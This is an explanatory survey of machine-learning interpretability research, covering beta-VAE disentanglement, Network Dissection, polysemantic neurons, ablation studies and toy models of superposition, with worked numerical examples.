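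Rolínek and colleagues give an example with a three-pixel image, which the decoder computes from latents *x* and *y* as (4*x* + *y*, −3*x* + *y*, 5*x* − *y*). The pixel directions for *x* and *y* have squared lengths of 50 and 3. If the noise levels multiply to 0.01, the lowest possible error is 2 × √(50 × 3) × 0.01, or about 0.245. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error is about 0.524, more than twice as much. The original directions are not quite perpendicular, and a rotation of about 5 degrees lowers the error to its minimum, about 0.232.

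*Principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard way to summarise data, also finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. A VAE does something similar in each small region of its latent space. But this similarity, like the argument of Burgess and colleagues, does not explain alignment when two factors matter equally.

The proof assumes that each latent is either nearly noiseless or pure noise that the decoder ignores. In the experiments, models entered this state early and stayed there for more than 90% of training. Stronger evidence comes from a control experiment in which Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder's noise be correlated, which restores the symmetry. The average disentanglement score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder with no noise. The decoder's directions also became almost as far from perpendicular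 as those of a random decoder.

So beta-VAE has an inductive bias that nobody designed. It recovers the true factors when they happen to lie along the locally perpendicular directions that this bias favors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, asked whether the standard test images met this condition by luck. They trained beta-VAE repeatedly and picked one run that had separated the factors and one that had mixed them. They then trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image that would make the mixed code easier to decode and the separated code harder. The pattern depended only on the image's factors, which did not change.

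The table shows the average mutual information gap (a score from 0 to 1) on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes. "Noise" means random noise as strong as the added pattern.

| Method | Original images | Added pattern | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| beta-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

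Each average covers ten runs whose scores vary a good deal, but the pattern lowered every VAE's score and random noise did not. The contrast was weaker on dSprites, where noise alone lowered beta-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14, while the pattern lowered it to 0.07. Retuning the regularisation restored the scores only at strengths where the models had stopped encoding some of the factors.

Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE, learns from the order of data in time, and the pattern did not harm it. SlowVAE also uses time and comes with a proof that its latents are identifiable, yet its score collapsed with the rest. Evidently, a proof that the ideal solution is unique does not guarantee that the trained network relies on the assumption behind the proof.

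### Extra information

One response to the theorem is to give the learner some information beyond the images, most directly labels. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that imprecise labels for 0.01–0.5% of the images were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets. For a data set the size of dSprites, 0.01% is about 74 images. Labels also remove the difficulty of choosing among seeds, but researchers must decide beforehand which factors to label.

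Khemakhem and colleagues use an additional variable *u* that comes with each input, such as a class label or the time of a recording. It need not identify any of the factors. Their model's prior *p*(*z*|*u*) changes with *u*, and the latents have to be independent only when *u* is fixed. In the example of the two Gaussian factors, both might have variance 1 in one class of images, while in another class the first has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. The rotated coordinates are still independent in the first class, but in the second class their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, a correlation of −0.6. The learner can rule them out because the latents must be independent in every class.

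If *u* shifted only the factors' averages, the rotated coordinates would be independent in both classes and the ambiguity would remain. But if *u* changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways, the theorem guarantees that each factor can be recovered up to its order and a stretching of its scale. The decoder can be almost any function that never gives the same noiseless output for different latent values. Hyvärinen and Morioka had earlier used time in a similar way, and Khemakhem and colleagues brought the idea into the VAE. On synthetic data, their model closely recovered the true joint distribution of data and latents, but an ordinary VAE did not.

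Pairs of observations can serve a similar purpose. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and colleagues consider pairs of images that share some factors and differ in the rest, such as nearby video frames. If only *z₁* changes between the two frames, a code that follows the true factors changes in one latent, while the rotated code changes in two. Requiring some latents to stay fixed within each pair therefore excludes the rotation. As *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) describes, the method compares the encoder's output distributions for the two images and treats the latents with the smallest KL divergence as shared.

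The method does not require knowing which factors changed, but accounts differ on whether it requires knowing how many did. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), it needs that number for each pair. The original paper generally does not assume the number is known. It uses a constant number to simplify the explanation, then adds a strategy for numbers that vary. Either way, two factors that always change together would remain inseparable.

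Sparsity can also supply the missing information. SlowVAE assumes that few factors change much from one moment to the next. Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) studied a learner with many prediction tasks, each of which depends on only a few factors. They proved that, under suitable conditions, choosing the sparsest predictors across all the tasks selects the disentangled code. For example, if a task depends on *z₁* alone, a predictor needs one latent from the true code but two from the rotated one. Sparsity here describes how factors change or how tasks use them, so the factors themselves can still be present in most inputs.

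### Is a disentangled code useful?

Even a method that recovers the factors may have little practical benefit. The 2019 study found that disentanglement did not reliably help models learn from fewer examples. Higher disentanglement scores correlated with higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants, but the correlation was weak or absent on some other data sets, such as the cars. Even where the correlation held, Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy, because some of the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains.

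Later that year van Steenkiste and two of the same researchers reported a benefit on a harder task, puzzles in which the solver chooses the missing picture in a grid from a set of candidates. Of the 3,600 solvers they trained, those working from more disentangled codes learned faster and needed fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues cite this result alongside work on fairness and on robots. Locatello later found that codes learned from pairs of images helped with abstract reasoning, fairness and strong generalisation.

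In 2021, Montero and colleagues withheld certain combinations of factors during training, then tested whether VAEs could reconstruct images with those combinations. The models succeeded only in the easier cases, and more disentangled models did no better. The decoder still failed when the researchers gave it the true factors directly, so even a perfect code was not enough in that test.

The two findings are compatible because van Steenkiste and colleagues measured how easily another network can use a code, while Montero and colleagues measured whether the network that maps factors to images can handle unfamiliar combinations. Bengio and colleagues had hoped for both, but the evidence is considerably better for ease of use. Montero and colleagues' finding also qualifies beta-VAE's early success on unseen combinations of shapes, which evidently does not extend to harder omissions from the training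 data.

### From independence to causes and geometry

Much of this research is now called *causal representation learning*. It aims to recover both the variables behind the data and the causal relations between them, so it does not assume that the variables are independent. Factors in the world often depend on each other, and a method that assumes independence will then get them wrong. But causal methods also need strong assumptions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives the example of hair length and gender, which are clearly distinct and statistically related, although it is hard to say what the direct causal link between them would be.

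They propose to restrict the decoder instead, as several earlier papers had done. In 2021 Horan and colleagues showed that the factors can be recovered if they are not Gaussian and the decoder is a *local isometry*, meaning that small steps of equal size in the latent space always change the image by the same amount. This rules out the construction in the 2019 proof, because converting uniform values to Gaussian ones and back stretches some regions and squeezes others. It does not rule out rotating Gaussian factors, which preserves distances, so the theorem has to exclude Gaussian factors. Gresele and colleagues proposed a looser condition the same year, under which different factors must change the image in perpendicular directions but may do so by different amounts.

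Simon and colleagues include this looser condition in their definition of a concept. They state that the data determine the factors without labels if the decoder is smooth and invertible, satisfies the condition, and meets some technical requirements. If the factors are independent, at most one may be Gaussian, as in linear ICA. Their claim also covers dependent factors, provided every combination of values is possible. In their experiments, networks trained to satisfy the condition reliably recovered the true factors.

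The requirement about combinations is needed because more than one description can have perpendicular directions. Suppose only the position of a ball on a rectangular field varies. We can describe it by its distances along the two sides, or by its distance and angle from some point. Both descriptions have perpendicular directions, since moving outwards is always at right angles to moving around. But in a rectangle the largest distances from the point occur only at certain angles, while every pair of side distances is possible, so only the side distances meet the second requirement. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring around that point, only distance and angle would meet it. Under these requirements, the "true" factors therefore depend on where the ball is allowed to go.

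Simon and colleagues' theorem does not conflict with the 2019 theorem, although they present it as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The 2019 theorem rules out recovery without inductive biases, and perpendicular effects are an inductive bias. The disagreement is about whether that bias holds for the concepts people care about. Perpendicularity depends on how one measures the difference between two images, here pixel by pixel, and Zietlow and colleagues changed which directions a VAE preferred by adding a faint pattern that left every factor intact. Turning an object and moving a lamp can both darken the same pixels, in which case their effects need not be perpendicular. Zietlow and colleagues left open whether natural data have the convenient structure of the standard test sets, and Simon and colleagues' proof cannot settle that because it assumes such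 structure.

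## Do single units in trained networks stand for single concepts?

Some units stand roughly for single concepts, but many respond to several unrelated things. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers of the 2010s, trained only to name the object or scene in a picture. Unlike beta-VAE, these classifiers had no training penalty to encourage separate factors, so any alignment between units and concepts was a by-product. Two early studies looked for such alignment and reached opposite conclusions.

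### Random directions can look meaningful too

A common way to interpret a unit is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) also did this for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units in a layer. They ranked images not used in training by the dot product of each image's activation vector with either a single unit's axis or a random direction.

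Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in a layer's activation space. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those furthest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Units and random directions also gave similar results in AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 object classes. The team concluded that units are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, which they thought cast doubt on the idea that networks disentangle factors across units.

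The conclusion is based on looking at a few rows of images, taken only from the very top of each ranking. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual inspection with an automatic score. They suspected that networks learn partly disentangled representations spontaneously, and they wanted to detect this structure and read out the separate factors. Their method works on convolutional layers, in which a unit applies the same weights at every position of the image and so produces a map of where it responds. It has five steps:

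1. Assemble images with labelled concepts. Their data set, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.
2. Run every image through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions (a quantile of 0.005).
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the regions above that level. These regions are the unit's mask.
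4. Compare the mask with each concept's labelled regions. The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU): the area that the mask and the concept share, divided by the area that either of them covers, with both areas added up over the data set.
5. Call the unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep only the one with the highest score.

The score for a whole layer is its number of *unique detectors*, meaning the number of different concepts that appear among its units' labels.

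A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a unit's mask and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels. An overlap of 77 pixels gives 77/(1,000 + 1,000 − 77), or just over 0.04, so the unit counts as a detector although 92% of its mask lies outside the concept. Some leniency is unavoidable because a unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the total area. Even if the whole mask fell on a colour that fills 10% of all pixels, the unit would score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

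Keeping one label per unit also hides responses to other concepts. For example, a unit's mask might cover 500 pixels of dogs and 500 pixels of cars, where each concept covers 2,000 pixels in total. Its IoU would be 500/(1,000 + 2,000 − 500) = 0.2 for both, five times the threshold. The method would record only a dog detector or a car detector, whichever scored slightly higher, and the layer's total would be the same as if the unit responded to dogs alone. Bau and colleagues note that one unit can detect several concepts, and they show two examples from GoogLeNet, another image classifier: a unit that responds to horses and dogs, and one that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these as generalisations of a concept, which seems fair for the four-legged animals and perhaps for the white shapes, but the IoU score cannot distinguish a generalisation from an arbitrary mixture.

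The method can also miss interpretable units, since a unit that tracks a concept missing from Broden gets a low score. Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 images that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, with the relevant patches highlighted. In the fifth and last convolutional layer (conv5), 194 of the 256 units had an interpretation that people agreed on. For these units, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. These results are decent support for the labels in the later layer, but they again cover only the strongest responses.

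### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues then tested the claim of Szegedy and colleagues. If most directions in a layer are interpretable, rotating the axes should change which concepts appear but not how many. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 and ran the same procedure on the new axes. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

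The rotation removes no information, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that a network can learn to use the rotated version. They kept the lower layers of an AlexNet fixed and retrained the upper ones, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained for scenes and for objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both kinds of network.

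The extended study gives a likely reason for the conflict with the 2013 result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a random combination of units looked highly consistent, but the combination's IoU over the whole data set was lower than that of the best single unit. A direction can therefore have consistent top images and still track the concept poorly in other images. The 2013 comparison could not detect this, so the rotation test is better evidence on whether the axes are special.

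Units can match concepts better than random directions do without each standing for a single concept. Suppose a concept's direction in a 256-dimensional space involves three units equally. Each of those units has a cosine of about 0.58 with it, while a random direction typically has one of about 0.06. Rotation would then sharply reduce the number of detectors even if no concept had a unit of its own. The result is what we would expect from features that are partly aligned with the units, and Bau and colleagues expected concepts often to involve several units.

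### Units that respond to several things

A unit can respond to images that look very different and still represent one concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of an output neuron for "bell pepper", which has to respond to red and green peppers, whole or cut, alone or in groups. The paper calls these appearances *facets*. Earlier methods generated a single image to maximise a neuron's activation and tended to blend the facets together. Nguyen and colleagues instead sorted the images that activated a neuron into clusters, averaged 15 images from the middle of each cluster, and started a separate generated image from each average.

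In the last layer, where each neuron stands for a class, the facets of each neuron clearly belonged together. In the two fully connected layers before it, many neurons seemed to combine very different things. One neuron's generated image looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this neuron might represent "something underwater". They could not tell whether such neurons really combine different things, detect an abstract concept, or only appear mixed because the clusters were imperfect. Two further visualisation methods did not answer the question.

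*Zoom In* (2020), by Olah and colleagues, describes a neuron in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs or shiny car fronts, which have no obvious visual property in common. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and proposed superposition as an explanation.

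*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) described a related problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often suggested a simple concept, but those from another collection of texts could suggest a different one. The same happened with combinations of neurons. A neuron can therefore seem monosemantic because the researcher's data contain only one of the things it responds to. This weakens any claim that rests on top examples from a single data set, including the claim that random directions are as meaningful as units.

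### Removing units

The studies so far describe what activates a unit. Researchers have also used *ablation* to test whether the network depends on the unit. They fix its output at zero and measure how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* whether the most selective units are also the most important. They measured a unit's *class selectivity* as the difference between its average activity for the class that activates it most and its average activity for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for all other classes has a selectivity of (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

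A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the photographs used to train AlexNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

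Morcos and colleagues also found that ablation impaired networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels more than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks with identical architecture and data, ablation impaired the five that generalised best less than the five that generalised worst. They suggested that highly selective units may not be necessary for good performance. However, they measured selectivity for classes and note that they did not examine selectivity for features. A unit that detects only wheels would respond to cars, buses and bicycles, so it would have low class selectivity despite being monosemantic.

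Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the ablations in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and measured accuracy for each class separately. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. With 365 classes, even a loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the average by less than 0.1 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

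Picking the worst of 365 classes will make almost any unit look important to some class, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation as Bau and colleagues. The worst drops were smaller for random directions than for units, so the concentration of damage is a real property of the units. Class selectivity predicted this worst drop fairly well but still predicted overall damage poorly, so the two ablation studies are consistent.

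These results show that units have specialised roles, but not that each unit has only one. One unit responded to signs on a white background, and removing it made the network worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The unit might represent one visual feature that these unrelated classes share, or several features, and we cannot tell which from accuracy by class. A class also depends on more than one unit. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, its accuracy fell by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

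### Why alignment is only partial

ReLU creates a privileged basis, but that does not explain why features should line up with its axes. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason based on two properties of biological neurons, which cannot fire at a negative rate and use energy when they fire.

Suppose two independent factors, *e₁* and *e₂*, are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two neurons encode them. A neuron that encodes only *e₁* needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity non-negative. A neuron that computes 0.8*e₁* − 0.6*e₂* can reach −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. Average energy, measured as mean squared activity, is the variance plus the square of the baseline. The variance is ⅓ in both cases, so the first neuron uses about 1.33 and the second about 2.29. Both codes carry the same information,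 but the one aligned with the factors uses much less energy.

Whittington and colleagues proved that when a linear code represents independent factors with symmetric ranges, and its neurons are non-negative with fixed total variance, the lowest-energy codes give each neuron at most one factor, though several neurons may share the same factor. In simulations, small linear networks separated six factors when the researchers imposed non-negativity and penalised both activity and weights, but mixed them when any one of these constraints was missing. A sparsity penalty did not separate the factors. Adding a ReLU to the latents of a beta-VAE also raised its mutual information gap on Shapes3D.

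The argument depends heavily on linearity. A second theorem, for networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, was wrong as first published because it did not require the neurons to respond linearly. The corrected version includes a counterexample in which a non-linear code mixes the factors, predicts the data exactly, and uses half the energy of the best linear code. So minimising energy use can favour mixing when neurons can respond non-linearly. In the simulations with non-linear data, Whittington and colleagues found mixed neurons in the early layers and separated ones only in the later layers.

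Mixing can also lower the penalty in a linear code if the factors are not free to vary separately. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the outcome depends mainly on which extreme values can occur together. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each have mean 0 and minimum −1. Separate neurons need baselines of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A neuron that adds the factors needs a baseline of 2 if both can be at their minimum at once, and its penalty is 4. But if that combination never occurs and the sum never falls below −1.2, the baseline is only 1.2 and the penalty is 1.44, which is lower than with separate neurons. In one of the paper's examples, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

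The same pattern appeared in non-linear networks. One network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. With non-negative neurons and energy penalties, different hidden units encoded the two answers. When the researchers removed extreme combinations from the training data, the units became increasingly mixed. Removing the diagonal of the grid of combinations, a more drastic change that left most of the extremes in place, did not cause mixing. The range of combinations in the data therefore predicted separation better than statistical independence, which the early disentanglement methods tried to impose.

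Neuroscientists still use this theory. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) uses the same two constraints to explain cells that specialise in one variable, such as the grid cells that represent an animal's position. Artificial networks satisfy the constraints less fully. A ReLU makes activations non-negative, and many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but a direct penalty on activity is less common. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some alignment in ordinary networks, but it does not imply that every unit will have one meaning.

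Ordinary training choices can also weaken the alignment between units and concepts. *Batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in the scene-trained AlexNet, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that it makes the axes easier to rotate during training. Morcos and colleagues found that it also lowers class selectivity while increasing the total information that units carry about the classes. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout, which switches off random units during training, to conv5. The layer then had far fewer interpretable units, and removing any one unit did less damage to any single class.

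Finally, the energy argument depends on having enough neurons. Dorrell and colleagues' theorem requires more neurons than factors, and the corrected theorem of Whittington and colleagues requires at least as many. Bau and colleagues tested the effect of layer size by widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units, with some changes to the layers above it. The wider network had many more unique detectors and almost the same accuracy, which suggests that some concepts had lacked their own units because the layer was too small. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant further gain. Bau and colleagues thought that AlexNet might have reached the limit of its ability to separate factors, or that recognising scenes might not need more concepts. The measurement could also explain the limit, since the method can count only concepts that Broden includes.

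## Why would a network store more features than it has dimensions?

A network can benefit from storing features in shared dimensions when most features are absent from most inputs. Two features that share a dimension interfere with each other only when they occur together, which seldom happens if both are rare. A layer that gives each feature its own dimension avoids this interference, but it has to leave out every feature that doesn't fit. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on made-up features. The networks dropped the extra features when features were common and stored them in shared dimensions when features were rare.

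### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a full list of the features in a trained image classifier, so it is hard to show that they outnumber its units. Elhage and colleagues got around this by generating the features themselves. Each input is a list of *n* numbers, which stand for the activations of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. Each number is active with probability *p*, in which case it takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. The toy network has to compress the list into *m* dimensions, fewer than *n*, and then rebuild it:

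*h* = *Wx* and *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*) = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*).

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction of feature *i*. To read that feature back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with the same direction, adds a bias *bᵢ* and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the average of

*I₁*(*x₁* − *x₁′*)² + *I₂*(*x₂* − *x₂′*)² + …,

where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*.

The set-up assumes that features are sparse, that there are more of them than neurons, and that some matter more than others. To support the first assumption, Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image contain no dog head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. The network in this set-up is trained to reproduce its features, whereas a real network is trained on some other task, and its features matter only as far as they help with that task. The importance weights represent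 how much each feature would help.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other.

The network can give the features opposite directions, +1 and −1, with no bias. Then *h* = *x₁* − *x₂*, and the outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is active, with value 0.7, then *h* = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which are both correct. If the second feature is also active, with value 0.4, then *h* = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.4. Whenever both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability *p*², so the expected loss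 is *p*²/3.

Alternatively, the network can store the first feature exactly and use the bias to output a constant for the second. The best constant is the second feature's mean, *p*/2, which makes the loss equal to that feature's variance. The square of an active value averages 1/3, so the feature's mean square is *p*/3 and its variance is *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

The table shows where the errors come from when *p* = 0.1.

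| Active features | Probability | Average squared error, opposite directions | Average squared error, first feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| First | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0 | 0.2858 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.3333 | 0.2858 |
| Expected loss | | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |

Superposition has the lower loss when *p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4, or *p* < 4/7. As features become rarer, its loss shrinks in proportion to *p*², while the loss from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to *p*, so superposition's relative advantage grows.

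The threshold depends on the distribution of the feature values. In the example from Shi and colleagues where features are either on or off, superposition has a loss of 2 when both features are on. This happens with probability *p*², so the expected loss is 2*p*². Dropping one feature and guessing its mean gives an expected loss of *p* − *p*², so superposition is better only when *p* is below 1/3.

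The threshold also depends on how important each feature is. Keep the original values between 0 and 1, and suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, which is at most 1. The loss is then (1 + *I*)*p*²/6 with opposite directions and *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4) if the network drops the second feature, so the threshold becomes 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). If the second feature is one tenth as important as the first, the threshold is 0.16. If it is ten times as important, the threshold is also 0.16, but above it the network should drop the first feature.

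Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. The second feature was either ignored, shared the dimension or had it to itself, and the boundaries between these regions looked sharp. They call this a *phase change*, meaning a sudden switch in the best weights. But their calculated version of the map compares only three fixed settings of the weights, so any switch between them has to be a jump.

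In a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind published an exact solution without biases that let the weights take any value. Some of the transitions were then smooth. He also found another kind of solution, for features that are both common and both matter. The two weights are nearly equal, at about 0.71, so each output is the average of the two features. When the features are equally important, the expected loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as the loss from storing one feature and guessing the mean of the other.

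The two-feature case also shows why it matters which features occur together. Opposite directions add no loss if the two features never occur together. If they always occur together but their values are independent, opposite directions give a loss of *p*/3, which is worse than dropping a feature. Storing the average of the two values gives a loss of only *p*/12, because each output is wrong by half the difference between them.

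Elhage and colleagues saw similar patterns in somewhat larger toy networks. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, and with the least room, merged them into one. Mutually exclusive features tended to get opposite directions.

### Larger toy networks

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A linear version, without the ReLU, always kept the five most important features in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in opposite pairs. This affected the less important features first, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. When features were rarest,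 every feature was in superposition. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions, with importance falling by 10% per feature, gave much the same results.

The linear version never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions. This follows from its loss, which has roughly two parts. One part, *Iᵢ*(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)², falls as the network represents feature *i* more fully. The other, *Iⱼ*(*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)², grows with the overlap between the directions of features *i* and *j*. With opposite directions and no ReLU, an input of (0.7, 0) would produce the output (0.7, −0.7), so the features would interfere even when only one was active.

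A ReLU makes negative overlap harmless when only one feature is active, because it sets negative readouts to zero. Positive overlap still causes errors, and a negative bias can remove some of them. In runs with five features in two dimensions, the network arranged all five as a pentagon when each was active 10% of the time. If the directions have length 1, an active feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the readout of each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 would remove the positive ones too, but would also lower the active feature's own output from 1 to 0.69. Longer direction vectors can correct this for strong values but not for weak ones at the same time, so the bias has to be a compromise. Elhage and colleagues found that training produced a slightly negative bias.

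Interference also makes the networks easier to attack. The output for one feature responds slightly to many other features, so an attacker can shift that output considerably by changing each of them a little. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

Several outside groups, including researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, reproduced the basic results, so they are probably not due to an error in the code. But the results depend on details of the model. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions.

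### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far only store features. Their compressed layer also has no privileged basis, so studying them cannot explain why a particular *neuron* is polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues next applied a ReLU to the compressed layer, which gave it neurons in the strict sense. In networks with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were common. As features became rarer, some neurons in a network became polysemantic while others stayed monosemantic. The test was somewhat artificial because the ReLU did not help with the task. When the researchers added biases to the neurons, training made every bias positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing.

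They therefore chose the task of computing each feature's absolute value, which needs the ReLU, and let feature values range from −1 to 1. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), two neurons can do this for one feature, and a network with three features and six neurons learned exactly that. The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. When features were common, each neuron again served one feature. When they were rare enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

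One of the network's tricks was to store two features on the same neuron with unequal weights. Suppose feature A enters the neuron with weight 2 and leaves with weight ½, while feature B enters with weight −½ and leaves with weight 2. When B is −1 and A is absent, the neuron's value is 0.5. The output for B is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct, and the output for A is only 0.25 instead of 0. When A is 1 and B is absent, the neuron's value is 2. The output for A is 1, which is correct, but the output for B is 4 instead of 0. A second neuron strongly inhibits B's output whenever A would disturb it, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. The network thus confines most of the interference to one direction, from A to B, and then suppresses it.

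At intermediate sparsity, many neurons in the toy networks had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from the main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. This could explain why a neuron can look monosemantic when researchers examine only the images or sentences that activate it most. Elhage and colleagues treat the resemblance to real neurons as suggestive. They also hypothesise that real networks noisily simulate larger, sparser networks, but the toy networks show only that this is possible.

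### How many features can fit?

A space with many dimensions has room for far more *nearly* perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) uses this idea to estimate how many such directions a language model can hold. But a direction that fits may still be hard to read, because several features are usually active at once and their interference adds up.

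*Compressed sensing*, a branch of mathematics, studies how few measurements are enough to recover a sparse list of numbers. In various settings, recovering a list of *n* numbers with at most *k* non-zero entries requires a number of measurements of at least order

*k* log(*n*/*k*),

and this order is also enough with suitable measurements and a suitable recovery method. With 10,000 features of which at most ten are active, the formula gives 10 × ln(1,000), or about 69 dimensions, times a constant that depends on the setting. Without superposition, the layer would need 10,000.

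The logarithm reflects how much information it takes to say which features are active. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten features out of 10,000, so specifying one choice takes about 111 bits. With a base-2 logarithm, the formula gives roughly 100 bits.

Elhage and colleagues proved that the lower limit applies to their model if the model recovers every such sparse input almost exactly and *W* roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. The toy model has only a single linear step followed by a ReLU, so it may need considerably more dimensions than compressed-sensing algorithms, which can use unlimited computation. Shi and colleagues report that with a single linear map, the number of dimensions needed to read back every combination of *k* active features grows almost as fast as *k*².

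Simple readouts can have substantial errors because feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues give a classical result that *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*, counting each pair twice. For 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore at least about 0.1. If ten features of strength 1 are active and their overlaps with an inactive feature's direction have random signs, a dot product with that direction would typically differ from the correct value of zero by about 0.1 × √10, or 0.3.

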